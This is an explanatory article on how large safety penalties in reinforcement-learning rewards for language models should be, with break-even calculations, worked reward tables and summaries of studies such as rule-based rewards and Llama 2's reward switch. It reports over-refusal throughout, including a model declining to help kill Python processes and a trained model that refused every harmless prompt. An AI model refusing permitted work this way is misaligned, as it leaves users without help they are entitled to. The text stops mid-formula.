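# Asymmetric penalties in safety reward functions: how hard to penalise unsafe and borderline outputs

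## What makes a safety penalty asymmetric?

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its outputs and making the high-scoring ones more likely. To make generative models safer, developers reduce the reward for outputs that break their rules and increase it for helpful outputs that follow them. A safety penalty is asymmetric when different failures lose different amounts of reward. Instructions for making a nerve agent may lose far more than a tasteless joke, and refusing a harmless question may lose more or less than the joke. The sizes of these penalties and the thresholds between them strongly influence which questions the trained model answers fully, answers partly or refuses.

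### How a score becomes behaviour

Engineers call the model in training the *policy*. For each prompt, it defines a probability distribution over possible outputs. In a training step, the policy samples one or more outputs for a prompt, a reward function gives each output a number, and an optimizer adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more probable. This is simpler than most reinforcement learning, in which an agent such as a robot acts many times and each action changes what it faces next. With language models, as Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, one prompt and one completion usually make up the whole episode, and the reward applies to the completion as a whole. A single dangerous sentence therefore lowers the reward for an otherwise useful page of chemistry, and only comparison with other samples, some with that sentence and some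 without, can reveal why the reward was low.

The number usually depends on scores from two other models. A *safety classifier*, or guard model, scores how likely an output is to break the safety rules. A *helpfulness reward model* scores how well the output serves the user, and is typically trained on people's choices between pairs of answers.

Training also includes a charge for moving away from the starting model, the *KL term*. It takes its name from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. With r for the reward, π for the policy and π₀ for the starting model, training maximises

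E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where β sets the strength of the charge. The term exists because learned reward models are imperfect, and a policy that chases their scores too far can end up producing repeated text or switching languages at random. It also puts a price on learning to refuse. Suppose a model refuses a certain prompt 1 percent of the time and training turns this into 99 percent, leaving the relative odds among its answers and among its refusals as they were. The divergence is then 0.98 × ln 99, or about 4.5. With β at 0.1, the switch pays only if it raises the expected reward by more than 0.45.

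### Three things people call borderline

Outputs that are neither clearly safe nor clearly unsafe are usually called "borderline". The term covers at least three situations that call for different penalties.

A *minor violation* is an output that clearly breaks the rules but is clearly low in severity, meaning that it will do little harm. An example is a children's story with one needlessly gory sentence. The safe-completions method developed for OpenAI's GPT-5 (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025, *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*) grades its penalty by severity, with intermediate safety scores for "borderline, low-severity violations". Severity is not always easy to rank, even within one rule. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (Jiang, Khodabande et al., 2026) used a language model to split each category of harm into subcategories, such as "severed body parts"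 under violence, order them from worst to mildest, and write guidelines that forbid the worst few and allow the rest. When the researchers inspected 100 pairs of guidelines that had already passed a statistical filter, they found 85 percent agreement with the intended order of strictness.

The classifier may also be *uncertain about an output*. For example, it may give a score of 0.5 to a paragraph on which household cleaners give off toxic gas when mixed, because a warning and a recipe contain much the same facts. That score means even odds of a violation, not a violation of half the severity, and the harm may be grave if the worse reading is right. A deployed system can pass such cases on. *UniGuard* (2026), for instance, tests a guard model that decides only when its confidence exceeds a threshold and otherwise defers to a person or a stronger model. A training run can seldom defer in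 this way, since every sampled output needs a numerical reward.

A confident score does not prove that a case is clear. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examines a guard model that reasons before its verdict and puts 99.8 percent of its scores at zero or one, which leaves almost no intermediate scores that a threshold could use to flag borderline cases. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) counts the cases that guard models get wrong with more than 90 percent confidence, and finds that some of the most accurate classifiers have comparatively unreliable confidence scores.

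*Reasonable policies differ* on some other outputs. The content is clear, but people disagree about whether to allow it. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of whether quoting a slur in a lesson about slurs breaks a rule against offensive language. The answer can also depend on the product. Jiang and colleagues observe that a response that suits a creative-writing assistant may break compliance rules at a financial firm.

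*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a guard model that labels borderline cases "controversial" rather than "safe" or "unsafe". The operator can count controversial content as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode). The report compares the modes by F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines how many unsafe items a classifier catches with how often the items it flags are in fact unsafe. On the Aegis prompt set, the largest version scored 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On OpenAI's moderation set, it scored 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode. Neither mode is correct in general, because the people who labelled the two sets followed different rules.

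In practice, a single label mixes these meanings. The Qwen Team varied the mix of safe and unsafe training data to get one classifier that leaned strict and one that leaned lenient, then labelled the examples they disagreed on as controversial. This method finds cases near a classifier's decision boundary, which is closer to "unsure" than to the label's official definition. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test built around Southeast Asian languages and cultures, uses "sensitive" as its middle label, both for outputs that most annotators called sensitive and for those where no majority existed. Annotators agreed noticeably less on "sensitive" than on "safe" or "harmful".

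Some of that disagreement is plain error. Oesterling and colleagues distinguish three causes: annotators misreading the task (by judging the user's prompt along with the reply, for instance), vague wording in the policy, and real differences in values. Better quality control helps with misreadings, clearer rules help with vagueness, and differences in values need deliberation. A majority vote hides which of these caused the disagreement, so a penalty based on the resulting label is applied the same way in all three cases.

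Before setting the penalty for a borderline output, a developer has to know why it was labelled borderline. If it is a minor violation, a small penalty applied every time makes sense. If it is uncertain whether the output is unsafe, the right penalty depends on how bad the output would be under the worse reading. If people disagree about what should be allowed, no penalty is right until someone chooses a policy.

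### Prompts and outputs

A prompt can be borderline even when every likely answer to it is clearly safe or clearly unsafe. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for the exact current, battery and wire length needed to set off a small pyrotechnic charge from 25 metres away. The user may be planning a fireworks display or an attack, and the prompt doesn't show which. OpenAI's o3, trained to decide between complying and refusing, supplied the figures. GPT-5 gave a safer answer to the same prompt by withholding the figures and pointing to published standards and manufacturers' data.

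GPT-5's reply is a *partial answer*, meaning that it helps as far as the rules allow and leaves out the dangerous detail. Such replies are hard to grade. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) examines 33 responses on which a human rater and an automated judge disagreed, and most of the disputes concerned "safe help", the category between refusal and compliance. In one dispute, the model declined to reproduce a long book excerpt and offered a summary. The sample is small, but the difficulty matters for training because a reward can encourage partial answers only as well as its graders can recognise them.

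Some rewards depend on the type of prompt as well as on the output. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) gives up to 1.5 for safety on harmful prompts and adds a separate reward for compliance only on prompts that are merely sensitive. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) prioritises safety on harmful prompts and uses the minimum of the scores on benign ones, so that a safe but useless reply cannot score well. Both designs need someone to sort the prompts correctly beforehand, which can be hard, as the fireworks question shows.

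The Qwen Team found that safety datasets disagree more about prompts than about responses. They suspect that some datasets allow a doubtful prompt on the assumption that the model will answer it safely, while others block it. The annotators of *SEA-SafeguardBench*, by contrast, agreed less about responses. Both findings can be true because the Qwen Team compared datasets with different rules, whereas these annotators all applied one set of guidelines. Organisations may differ more about which questions to allow, even if a long answer is harder to judge than a short question.

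### Four numbers and two thresholds

A simple reward of this kind needs only four numbers.

| What the policy produces | Reward | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| Safe answer | h | 1 |
| Borderline answer | h − w | 0.7 |
| Unsafe answer | −L | −4 |
| Refusal | f | 0.1 |

Here h is the helpfulness reward, w is the *weak penalty* and L is the *strong penalty*. An unsafe answer gets no credit for being helpful, so a clear bomb recipe scores the same −L as a confusing one. f can be negative, zero or slightly positive (for example, for a refusal that gives a reason and suggests an alternative).

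The safety classifier's score determines which row applies, and a *threshold* is a score at which the row changes. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, with answers below 0.3 counted as safe and answers above 0.7 as unsafe. With the values in the table, an answer that scores 0.69 gets a reward of 0.7, while one that scores 0.71 gets −4. For an answer this close to the upper threshold, shifting the threshold slightly can change the reward more than halving L. These thresholds sort outputs by how likely they are to break the rules, so if "borderline" is supposed to mean a minor violation, the developer also needs a severity score.

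None of the four numbers means much alone. Adding 5 to all of them doesn't change which behaviour training favours, because every option gains equally. Doubling them has the same effect as halving β. A penalty of 10 may therefore be harsh in one system and mild in another, depending on the gap between h and f and the strength of the KL term.

### Which asymmetry?

People who call a penalty asymmetric may have any of several comparisons in mind.

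One asymmetry is between the rewards for *unsafe and borderline outputs*, −L and h − w. Not every reward function has it. In the simplest one the Qwen Team tried, an output earned 1 if the guard model judged it safe and 0 if unsafe or controversial, so in the notation above, h = 1, w = 1 and L = 0. A guard would normally judge a refusal safe, so refusing earns as much as a good answer, with less risk. The team warned that a model trained this way might learn to refuse everything.

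Another comparison is between *missed harm and needless refusal*, which applies even when no output is borderline. An unsafe answer scores −L where a refusal would have scored f, a loss of 4.1 with the values in the table. Refusing when a safe answer was available scores f instead of h, a loss of 0.9. The Qwen Team's second reward has this kind of asymmetry, since an unsafe response scores at most −10 and a refusal at most −5, while any other response receives its helpfulness score. However, all the training prompts were harmful, so the penalty applied to refusals of requests that many developers would want the model to decline, and the reward directly encouraged the model to find something safe to offer in reply.

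The last asymmetry is a *penalty above a limit without credit below it*, or a rectified penalty. Suppose the limit is a classifier score of 0.3, and an answer loses twice its excess over the limit. An answer that scores 0.5 loses 0.4, while answers that score 0.2 and 0.02 lose nothing. If the penalty were instead twice the whole score, moving from 0.2 to 0.02 would gain 0.36, so the policy could increase its reward by cutting useful material worth 0.3 from an answer that was already acceptable. The reward in the table avoids this because all safe answers receive h, however safe they are.

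The instruction to "penalise unsafe outputs more" is therefore incomplete. Raising L widens the gap between the penalties for unsafe and borderline answers, and also raises the penalty for missed harm relative to needless refusal. Raising w narrows the gap between unsafe and borderline answers without changing the balance between missed harm and needless refusal.

### What the numbers have to achieve

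*Over-refusal* means refusing a request that the model could have answered safely. In a 2023 example from Lambert, a user asked Anthropic's Claude 2.1 how to kill all the Python processes on a server (that is, stop some programs), and the model apologised and said it should not help with harming processes. Lambert adds that such failures result not only from training but also from how a company deploys a model, including the standing instructions it supplies. Still, *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) describes over-refusal as a frequent result of existing safety training.

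*Task competitiveness* is how well a safety-trained model does ordinary tasks compared with the same model without that training. The Qwen Team, for example, tested its model on competition mathematics, programming and science questions before and after safety training. Task competitiveness is separate from whether a model refuses harmless questions, because a model could refuse to discuss Python processes and still solve as many equations as before, or answer every harmless question but answer some of them worse.

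Before language models became the usual subject, researchers were already asking how large a safety penalty should be. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022), an agent that enters an unsafe state stays there and receives a reward of −C at every step from then on. The problem is to find a C large enough that every safe action has a higher long-run value than any unsafe one. According to *ROSARL* (2023), many approaches assign arbitrary penalties to unsafe states.

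It is easy to make the penalty large enough for a language model, because the model can nearly always avoid an unsafe output by refusing. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* acknowledges that a model can be safe by refusing everything. It is harder to choose the thresholds, and the sizes of L and w relative to h and f, so that the policy avoids unsafe outputs, still gives full or partial answers when it can do so safely, and doesn't get worse at everything else.

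## How large must a penalty be before refusing pays better than answering?

Refusing earns more reward than answering once the expected loss from breaking the rules exceeds the extra reward a safe answer would earn over a refusal. No single penalty is large enough for every prompt, because the size needed depends on how risky the prompt is and on the reward for refusing or giving a more limited answer.

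### The break-even risk

Take one prompt, and suppose that an answer to it would be unsafe with probability p_u, borderline with probability p_b, and safe the rest of the time. With h for a safe answer, h − w for a borderline one and −L for an unsafe one, answering earns on average

(1 − p_u − p_b) · h + p_b · (h − w) − p_u · L

which simplifies to

h − p_b · w − p_u · (h + L)

An unsafe answer earns h + L less than a safe one because it loses the helpfulness reward h and incurs the penalty L. A refusal always earns f, so a policy that maximises expected reward answers when the expected reward for answering is greater than f.

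If no answer is borderline, the condition becomes p_u < (h − f) / (h + L). The right-hand side is the *break-even risk*, the probability of an unsafe output at which answering and refusing earn the same. With h = 1 and f = 0, it is 1 / (1 + L).

| Strong penalty L | Break-even risk, f = 0 | Break-even risk, f = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 20% | 30% |
| 9 | 10% | 15% |
| 99 | 1% | 1.5% |

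Raising L from 1 to 9 makes refusal better on prompts with a risk between 10 and 50 percent. Raising it from 9 to 99 does the same for prompts with a risk between 1 and 10 percent. If most borderline prompts have a risk of a few percent, the second increase will turn many more answers into refusals than the first.

A developer can also choose the highest tolerable risk p* first and solve for L, which gives L = (h − f) / p* − h. With h = 1 and f = 0, tolerating one unsafe answer in a thousand requires L = 999.

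The KL term changes the level of risk at which the model switches from answering to refusing. In the earlier example, the model switched only if refusing gained it more than 0.45. With L at 9 and f at 0, that happens when the risk is nearly 15 percent, compared with 10 percent without the KL term.

### A prompt whose answers are mostly borderline

Suppose a user asks for a scene from a horror story for teenagers, and most of the model's drafts are slightly gorier than the rules allow. These are borderline in the sense of minor violations. Let p_b be 60 percent, p_u 2 percent and L 9. Then a full answer earns

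1 − 0.6w − 0.02 × 10 = 0.8 − 0.6w

If a refusal scores 0, refusing scores higher than answering once w exceeds about 1.33. That is more than the whole helpfulness reward, so the borderline scene would have to score below zero. If a refusal scores −0.5 instead, w must exceed about 2.17.

Now suppose the model can also write a version that cuts away before the injury. This partial answer carries no risk and earns 0.6, which is more than the full answer earns once w exceeds about 0.33. Refusing earns 0, so it is never the best option, however large w becomes.

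| Weak penalty w | Full answer earns | Best choice if refusal earns 0 | Best choice if refusal earns −0.5 | Best choice with a partial answer worth 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.68 | Full answer | Full answer | Full answer |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | Full answer | Full answer | Partial answer |
| 1.0 | 0.20 | Full answer | Full answer | Partial answer |
| 1.5 | −0.10 | Refusal | Full answer | Partial answer |
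| 2.5 | −0.70 | Refusal | Refusal | Partial answer |

The same weak penalty can make the model more careful or make it refuse, depending on what else it can say and how much reward that gets. With w at 1.5, the model writes the tamer scene if that option is available, and refuses if it has no better alternative. Penalising refusal at that setting without offering a partial answer sends the model back to the gory scene.

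If the grader mistakes the tamer scene for a refusal, the scene earns 0 and the model has no incentive to write it. The model also has to produce such scenes occasionally during training, or there is nothing to reinforce. A high reward for polite refusals can also lead the model to refuse instead. With f at 0.7, refusing scores higher than the partial answer at any w, and higher than the full answer once w exceeds about 0.17.

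The threshold also depends on p_u, the risk of a clearly unsafe output. If p_u were 8 percent instead of 2, the full answer would score 0.2 − 0.6w, and a refusal, which scores 0, would score higher once w exceeded about 0.33. A weak penalty that causes no refusals on one prompt can therefore cause them on a riskier one.

### The same rule outside safety training

The break-even calculation is much older than language models. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, considers classifiers for which some mistakes are worse than others, and chooses the action with the lowest expected loss. This can mean acting as if the less likely possibility were true; for example, a bank may reasonably block a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

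With two possible truths and two actions, the threshold is the loss from a false alarm divided by the sum of the losses from a false alarm and a missed case. In a safety reward, a false alarm is a needless refusal, which loses h − f compared with answering, and a missed case is an unsafe answer, which loses L + f compared with refusing. These losses add up to h + L, so the threshold is (h − f)/(h + L), which is again the break-even risk.

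Elkan adds that no one should choose an action if another is at least as good whatever the truth is. This is why refusal is never preferable to the risk-free partial answer. It also explains the danger in the Qwen Team's simplest reward, where a refusal scored at least as well as every answer.

There is a warning in the same work about counting a loss twice. A well-known dataset of German loan applicants came with a cost table that charged the bank 1 for turning away a good customer and nothing for turning away a bad one. But the bank's cash is the same in both cases, since it lends nothing, and the profit it missed belongs in the row for approved loans. A reward designer makes a similar mistake by giving a safe answer 1 and then taking 1 off a refusal "because the user lost a useful answer". The gap between them is now 2, although the user lost only 1. (A charge for refusing can still be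 deliberate, as with the Qwen Team's penalties, but it should stand for some further cost or purpose.)

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, studied pattern-recognition systems that may decline to classify an item. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* shows that, under Chow's cost model, a system should abstain when the expected cost of a prediction exceeds the cost of rejecting. If a mistake costs 1 and a correct prediction costs 0, the system should abstain whenever its chance of error exceeds the rejection cost. When the safety rewards are put on the same scale, the rejection cost is (h − f) / (h + L), which equals the break-even risk.

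Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, apply the idea to factual questions. They propose telling a model to answer only if it is more than t confident, with 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a loss of t / (1 − t) for a mistake. For a confidence of 90 percent the loss is 9, which matches the 10 percent risk in the table above. (They print a penalty of 2 for 75 percent, but their formula gives 3.)

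Other researchers use different numbers for the same decision. The rewards in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) are 1 − t for a correct answer, −t for a mistake and 0 for abstaining. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tests a version that gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a mistake and t for abstaining. With t at 90 percent:

| Scoring rule | Correct | Wrong | Abstain |
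|---|---|---|---|
| Kalai and colleagues | 1 | −9 | 0 |
| *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* | 0.1 | −0.9 | 0 |
| Moon | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |

All three scoring schemes favour answering above 90 percent confidence and abstaining below it. The last one has no penalty and sets this threshold through the credit it gives for abstaining.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training algorithm, scores each output against others sampled for the same prompt. Its standard form subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) shows that this division can cancel out the size of a penalty. If seven of eight sampled answers earn 1 and the other earns −L, the bad answer gets a training signal of about −2.65 whether L is 1 or 99. L affects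 the signal only when the group contains a third reward value, such as the reward for a refusal.

He and colleagues found that groups with three values were rare in training and became rarer. When they removed the division and also limited the size of the rewards, a single model learned to respond to different confidence targets. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the model's abstention rate rose from about 19 to about 49 percent, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from roughly 68 to 81 percent. A model trained with the older method abstained almost equally often at every target.

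### Do trained models switch at the break-even point?

Experiments on wrong answers can test the rule, because a program can mark a maths problem more reliably than a classifier can judge harm. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained a small model on grade-school maths with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty for a wrong answer. The model started at 70 percent accuracy, so the break-even penalty was 2.34. It still answered after training with a penalty about a quarter above that, but almost stopped answering when the penalty was roughly four times the break-even value.

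One likely reason for the gap is that training changes the risk. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this on a logic task, where the model could attempt a solution that a program would check or take a smaller, certain reward for an unchecked claim. In a control group, attempts were rewarded at random, at the model's original success rate, so improving did not increase the reward. They ran nine matched pairs with rewards that initially favoured the certain option. Five of the nine models with real checking still ended up attempting most problems, because they had improved enough for attempts to earn a higher average reward. All nine models in the control group stopped attempting them.

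p_u can fall in the same way during safety training, as the model learns to leave out dangerous details. A prompt that starts above the break-even risk may end below it if the model keeps answering long enough to improve.

The formula also treats each prompt separately, whereas training adjusts weights that all prompts share, so rewards on some prompts can change the answers to others. Bottman and Oblomkov saw this in two models trained to judge whether programs contained bugs. When reporting a bug in a faulty program earned on average twice the reward of calling it correct, the models still recognised 79 and 78 percent of the correct programs. When it earned three times the reward, they recognised only 45 and 52 percent, even though reporting a bug in a correct program was never rewarded. A strong incentive to refuse risky requests could plausibly also make a model refuse harmless ones.

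Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0 to 20 while training a small model on logic puzzles. With no penalty, the model answered almost everything and got about 15 percent wrong. With a penalty of 1, it abstained on 60 percent of the hard puzzles and 10 percent of the easy ones, and its errors fell below 2 percent. With a penalty of 20, it abstained on every puzzle.

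The model trained with a penalty of 20 missed a better policy. Under the rule, it should still answer whenever it is more than about 95 percent confident, and enough puzzles met that threshold to make answering worthwhile. When Mohamadi and colleagues took the model they had trained with a penalty of 10 and scored it with a penalty of 20, it earned an average of 0.559, compared with 0 for always abstaining.

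### Can a model estimate its own risk?

A model can't follow the rule prompt by prompt unless something inside it tracks how likely its answer is to be unsafe. Evidence on whether models track the accuracy of their answers to factual questions is mixed. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the model's confidence matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards.

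Simply telling a model the penalty does not work well. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 leading models of 2025 that a wrong answer would carry a penalty, which they set as high as 100. Most models abstained less than 1 percent of the time and got more than 10 percent of the questions wrong. In a later test that Moon describes, four frontier models abstained more as the required confidence rose, but at 75 and 90 percent they still scored worse than they would have by never answering.

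Moon separates several possible failures: the model may not treat abstaining as an available reply, may not compare its confidence with the threshold, or may have no usable estimate of that confidence. In open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20 to 91 percent. With that line in place, raising the required confidence from 50 to 90 percent changed abstention by less than one percentage point. The models barely responded to the threshold even when Moon gave them the probability that their answer was correct, so poor confidence estimates can't fully explain the result. A high refusal rate is therefore weak evidence that a model is weighing risks.

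A larger L makes accurate risk estimates more important. With L at 99, h at 1 and f at 0, answering a prompt with a true risk of 0.5 percent has an expected reward of 0.5, but a model that estimates the risk at 2 percent will refuse. If the true risk is 3 percent and the model estimates it at 0.5 percent, it will answer and lose 2 on average. Few people could tell a prompt with a 0.5 percent risk from one with a 3 percent risk by reading them.

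*Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a study of pattern recognition, shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes. For a safety reward, that might mean a stricter threshold for a category of harm whose risk the model tends to underestimate.

Developers can also measure the point at which a model switches from answering to refusing. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) fits a curve to a model's choices to find the confidence level at which it is equally likely to answer or abstain. Developers could use the same method, with estimates of risk in place of confidence, to measure how far a safety-trained model's switching point is from the one that L and f imply.

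### Does L reflect real harm?

The formula shows which choice earns more reward, but that choice is better for people only if the rewards reflect what is at stake. Using a single penalty L for every violation gives them all the same break-even risk. With L at 9, a model would answer a question with a 5 percent risk of helping someone make a nerve agent as readily as one with a 5 percent risk of producing a tasteless joke.

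In Elkan's card-payment example, the threshold for blocking a payment falls as the amount rises. The bank gains $20 by blocking a fraudulent payment and loses $20 by blocking a legitimate one, because that annoys the customer. Approving a legitimate payment earns 2 percent of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. On these figures, the bank should block a $100 payment when the chance of fraud exceeds about 15 percent, and a $10,000 payment when it exceeds about 2 percent. Making L grow with severity would similarly lower the break-even risk for graver harms.

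Harm from text is much harder to quantify than a card payment. Kalai and colleagues say that the ideal penalty might reflect likely real-world harm, but they call this "impractical" because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. They also acknowledge that their scheme does not distinguish between small and large errors. They propose stating the threshold openly, even if it is somewhat arbitrary. A safety team can similarly publish the risk it will tolerate for each category of harm and derive L from that, which at least gives outsiders a figure they can dispute.

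The team could instead keep L fixed and vary f, the reward for refusing. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) does this for models that search for answers. It estimates how likely the model is to get each training question right, and gives a larger reward for abstaining on questions the model is likely to get wrong. It also lowers that reward if the model starts abstaining too often. In a safety reward, raising f with the severity of the possible harm would also lower the break-even risk, but if f rose above the value of a partial answer, the model would score higher by refusing outright than by answering in part.

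## How can the penalty be written into the reward?

A developer can combine a helpfulness score and a safety score into one reward in several ways, and the formula can change which response earns the most. Suppose a user asks how thieves open cars by relaying the signal from a key fob. Here are four possible responses, with both scores running from 0 to 1:

| Response | What it contains | Helpfulness h | Safety s |
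|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | Working instructions for building the device | 1 | 0 |
| Borderline | The method and the type of equipment (a minor violation) | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Partial | The general idea, and how owners can protect their cars | 0.6 | 1 |
| Bare refusal | One sentence declining to help | 0.1 | 1 |

The next table shows their rewards under each formula explained below, with the highest in each row in bold. The rows use different scales, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

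| Form of reward | Unsafe | Borderline | Partial | Bare refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single line at s = 0.5 | −4 | **0.9** | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Single line at s = 1 | −4 | −4 | **0.6** | 0.1 |
| Straight deduction, L = 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.3 | **0.6** | 0.1 |
| Switch at s = 0.15, ordinary prompt | 0 | **0.9** | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Switch, prompt marked as risky | 0 | 0.6 | **1** | **1** |
| Tiers, prompt marked "answer" | 0 | −0.1 | **1.6** | −0.23 |
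| Tiers, prompt marked "refuse" | 0 | −0.1 | 0.27 | **1.1** |
| Deductions by severity | 0 | 1.2 | **1.8** | 0.3 |
| Classifier's probability | 0 | 0.6 | **1** | **1** |
| Product of h and s | 0 | 0.54 | **0.6** | 0.1 |
| Logarithm of the product (unsafe s = 0.01) | −4.6 | −0.62 | **−0.51** | −2.3 |

### A single line or a straight deduction

The simplest form draws one line through the safety scores, at a threshold t:

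R = h if s ≥ t, and R = −L if s < t

With the line at 0.5, the borderline answer earns the most. With the line at 1, the partial answer does. Raising L from 4 to 40 changes neither result, because L only affects responses below the line. (It still matters when the model can't be sure which side of the line its answer will fall on, as in the break-even calculation.)

If the line is at 0.5, the model gains nothing by improving an answer's safety from 0.6 to 1. If the line is at 1, the borderline answer gets the same penalty as the build instructions, so a model whose answer is going to score below 1 has no reason to keep the score close to 1.

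A straight deduction avoids the jump by charging in proportion to the missing safety:

R = h − L(1 − s)

Here the partial answer scores higher than the borderline one once L exceeds 0.75, and the refusal scores higher than the unsafe answer once L exceeds 0.9. Once L exceeds 2, the refusal also scores higher than the borderline answer. The four therefore rank as partial, borderline, refusal, unsafe only when L is between 0.9 and 2. Taking 9 off the unsafe answer's reward also takes 3.6 off the borderline answer's, which leaves the borderline answer at −2.7.

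A linear penalty fixes the ratio between the penalties for borderline and unsafe answers. An answer with a safety score of 0.6 always loses 40 percent of what a completely unsafe one loses. Setting the two amounts separately requires a step or a bend in the formula, as in a rectified penalty.

### A switch between two reward models

Meta's Llama 2 (2023) is an early example of a step in the reward. It was trained with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. Training used the safety score if it fell below a threshold, reportedly 0.15, or if the prompt had been marked in advance as likely to draw unsafe answers. Otherwise, it used the helpfulness score.

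On an ordinary prompt, the borderline answer gets the highest reward, since its safety score of 0.6 is well above the threshold and no longer affects the reward. The switch also has the odd effect of giving a nearly worst answer a higher reward than the bare refusal. An answer with a safety score of 0.14, just below the threshold, gets a reward of 0.14, while the refusal gets its helpfulness score of 0.1.

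On a prompt marked as risky, the partial answer and the bare refusal both earn 1, so the reward does not favour offering something safe and useful over refusing outright.

### Ranked tiers with fitted weights

A developer can rank the possible responses and use a program to find weights that reproduce the ranking, instead of choosing a penalty. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI did this.

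The team first broke its rules into *propositions*, which are yes-or-no statements about a response, such as "contains a short apology" or "uses judgmental language". A language model estimated the probability that each was true. Combinations of propositions then defined five tiers: ideal, acceptable with faults of style, unacceptable but free of disallowed content, illogical, and containing disallowed content. The total reward is linear in these probabilities:

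R = R_help + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

R_help is the score from a helpfulness reward model, each φ is the probability of a proposition or tier, and each w is a weight (unrelated to the weak penalty w).

To fit the weights, the team generated four responses of known rank for each prompt. For a request that the model should refuse, these were one perfect refusal, two flawed refusals and one response with the disallowed content. For every pair in which one response ranked higher, the program tried to minimise

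max(0, 1 + R(worse) − R(better))

This loss reaches zero once the better response leads by at least 1. If every pair reaches that margin, the perfect refusal leads a flawed one by at least 1 and the disallowed response by at least 2. Wider gaps don't reduce the loss further, so the penalty ends up roughly as large as needed to outweigh the helpfulness model. The procedure doesn't measure harm, so two disallowed responses get the same target margin even if one is far more dangerous.

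People then judged the models trained in three ways:

| Training | Responses free of disallowed content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety feedback | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

F1 here combines the two percentages with equal weight. On that measure, a model with no safety training beats one trained on human safety feedback. This reflects the test more than the models, because the first column counts all responses and the model should have answered 283 of the 353 prompts. On 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, an automated version of the same measure gave 69.3 percent for helpfulness only, 96.0 for rule-based rewards and 99.8 for human feedback. Rule-based rewards were therefore slightly less safe than human feedback but led to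 far fewer needless refusals. All three models scored similarly on four general tests of knowledge and reasoning.

In its first run, the human-feedback model refused every harmless prompt in the test set. Only a third of the harmless prompts in its training data came with a badly rated refusal, so the reward model learned to score refusals almost as highly as helpful answers (in the earlier notation, f was nearly as high as h). The faulty safety data made up only 1 percent of the reward model's training set. Mu and colleagues added a refusal to the lower-ranked responses for each harmless prompt and retrained the model to get the 84.7 percent in the table.

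They also tried setting the weights by hand, which tests the size of the penalty more directly. The five tiers received 1, 1/3, −1/3, −1/3 and −1, and a second run multiplied all of these by 10. On a smaller model, automated grading gave these results:

| Weights | Responses free of disallowed content | Harmless requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted | 94.5% | 93.7% |
| Set by hand | 96.2% | 90.3% |
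| Set by hand, times 10 | 98.6% | 87.7% |

(The headings of these two columns appear to be swapped in the paper's appendix. The order here follows its text.)

A tenfold increase in the penalties raised the safety score by 2.4 points and lowered the score on harmless requests by 2.6 points, though the second difference is not much larger than its statistical error. One likely reason for the small effect is that the increase also raised the penalty for refusing a harmless request, from 1/3 to 3.3. The safety rules therefore counted for more relative to the helpfulness model and the KL term, but the balance within the rules between missed harm and needless refusal did not change.

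Assigning a tier requires first deciding what the model should do with the prompt, and this decision matters most for partial answers. The table at the start of this section adds the hand-set weights to h. The borderline answer counts there as disallowed content. The partial answer counts as ideal on a prompt marked "answer", where it earns 1.6, but as unacceptable on one marked "refuse", where it earns 0.27. Automatic marking is not always right. People agreed with 85 percent of the "answer" marks and 90 percent of the "refuse" marks in the training prompts.

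The same rows show why the weights need to be large enough compared with h. On a prompt marked "answer", the unsafe response earns 0, because its helpfulness of 1 cancels the penalty, while the needless refusal earns less, at −0.23. If the weights are multiplied by 10, the unsafe response earns −9, which is lower than the refusal's −3.2.

### Deductions sized by severity

A reward can also list particular failures and charge a set amount for each. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026) trained a small Google model to interview simulated psychiatric patients. After each interview, a larger model graded the transcript and computed

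R = 3C − F₁ − F₂ − E

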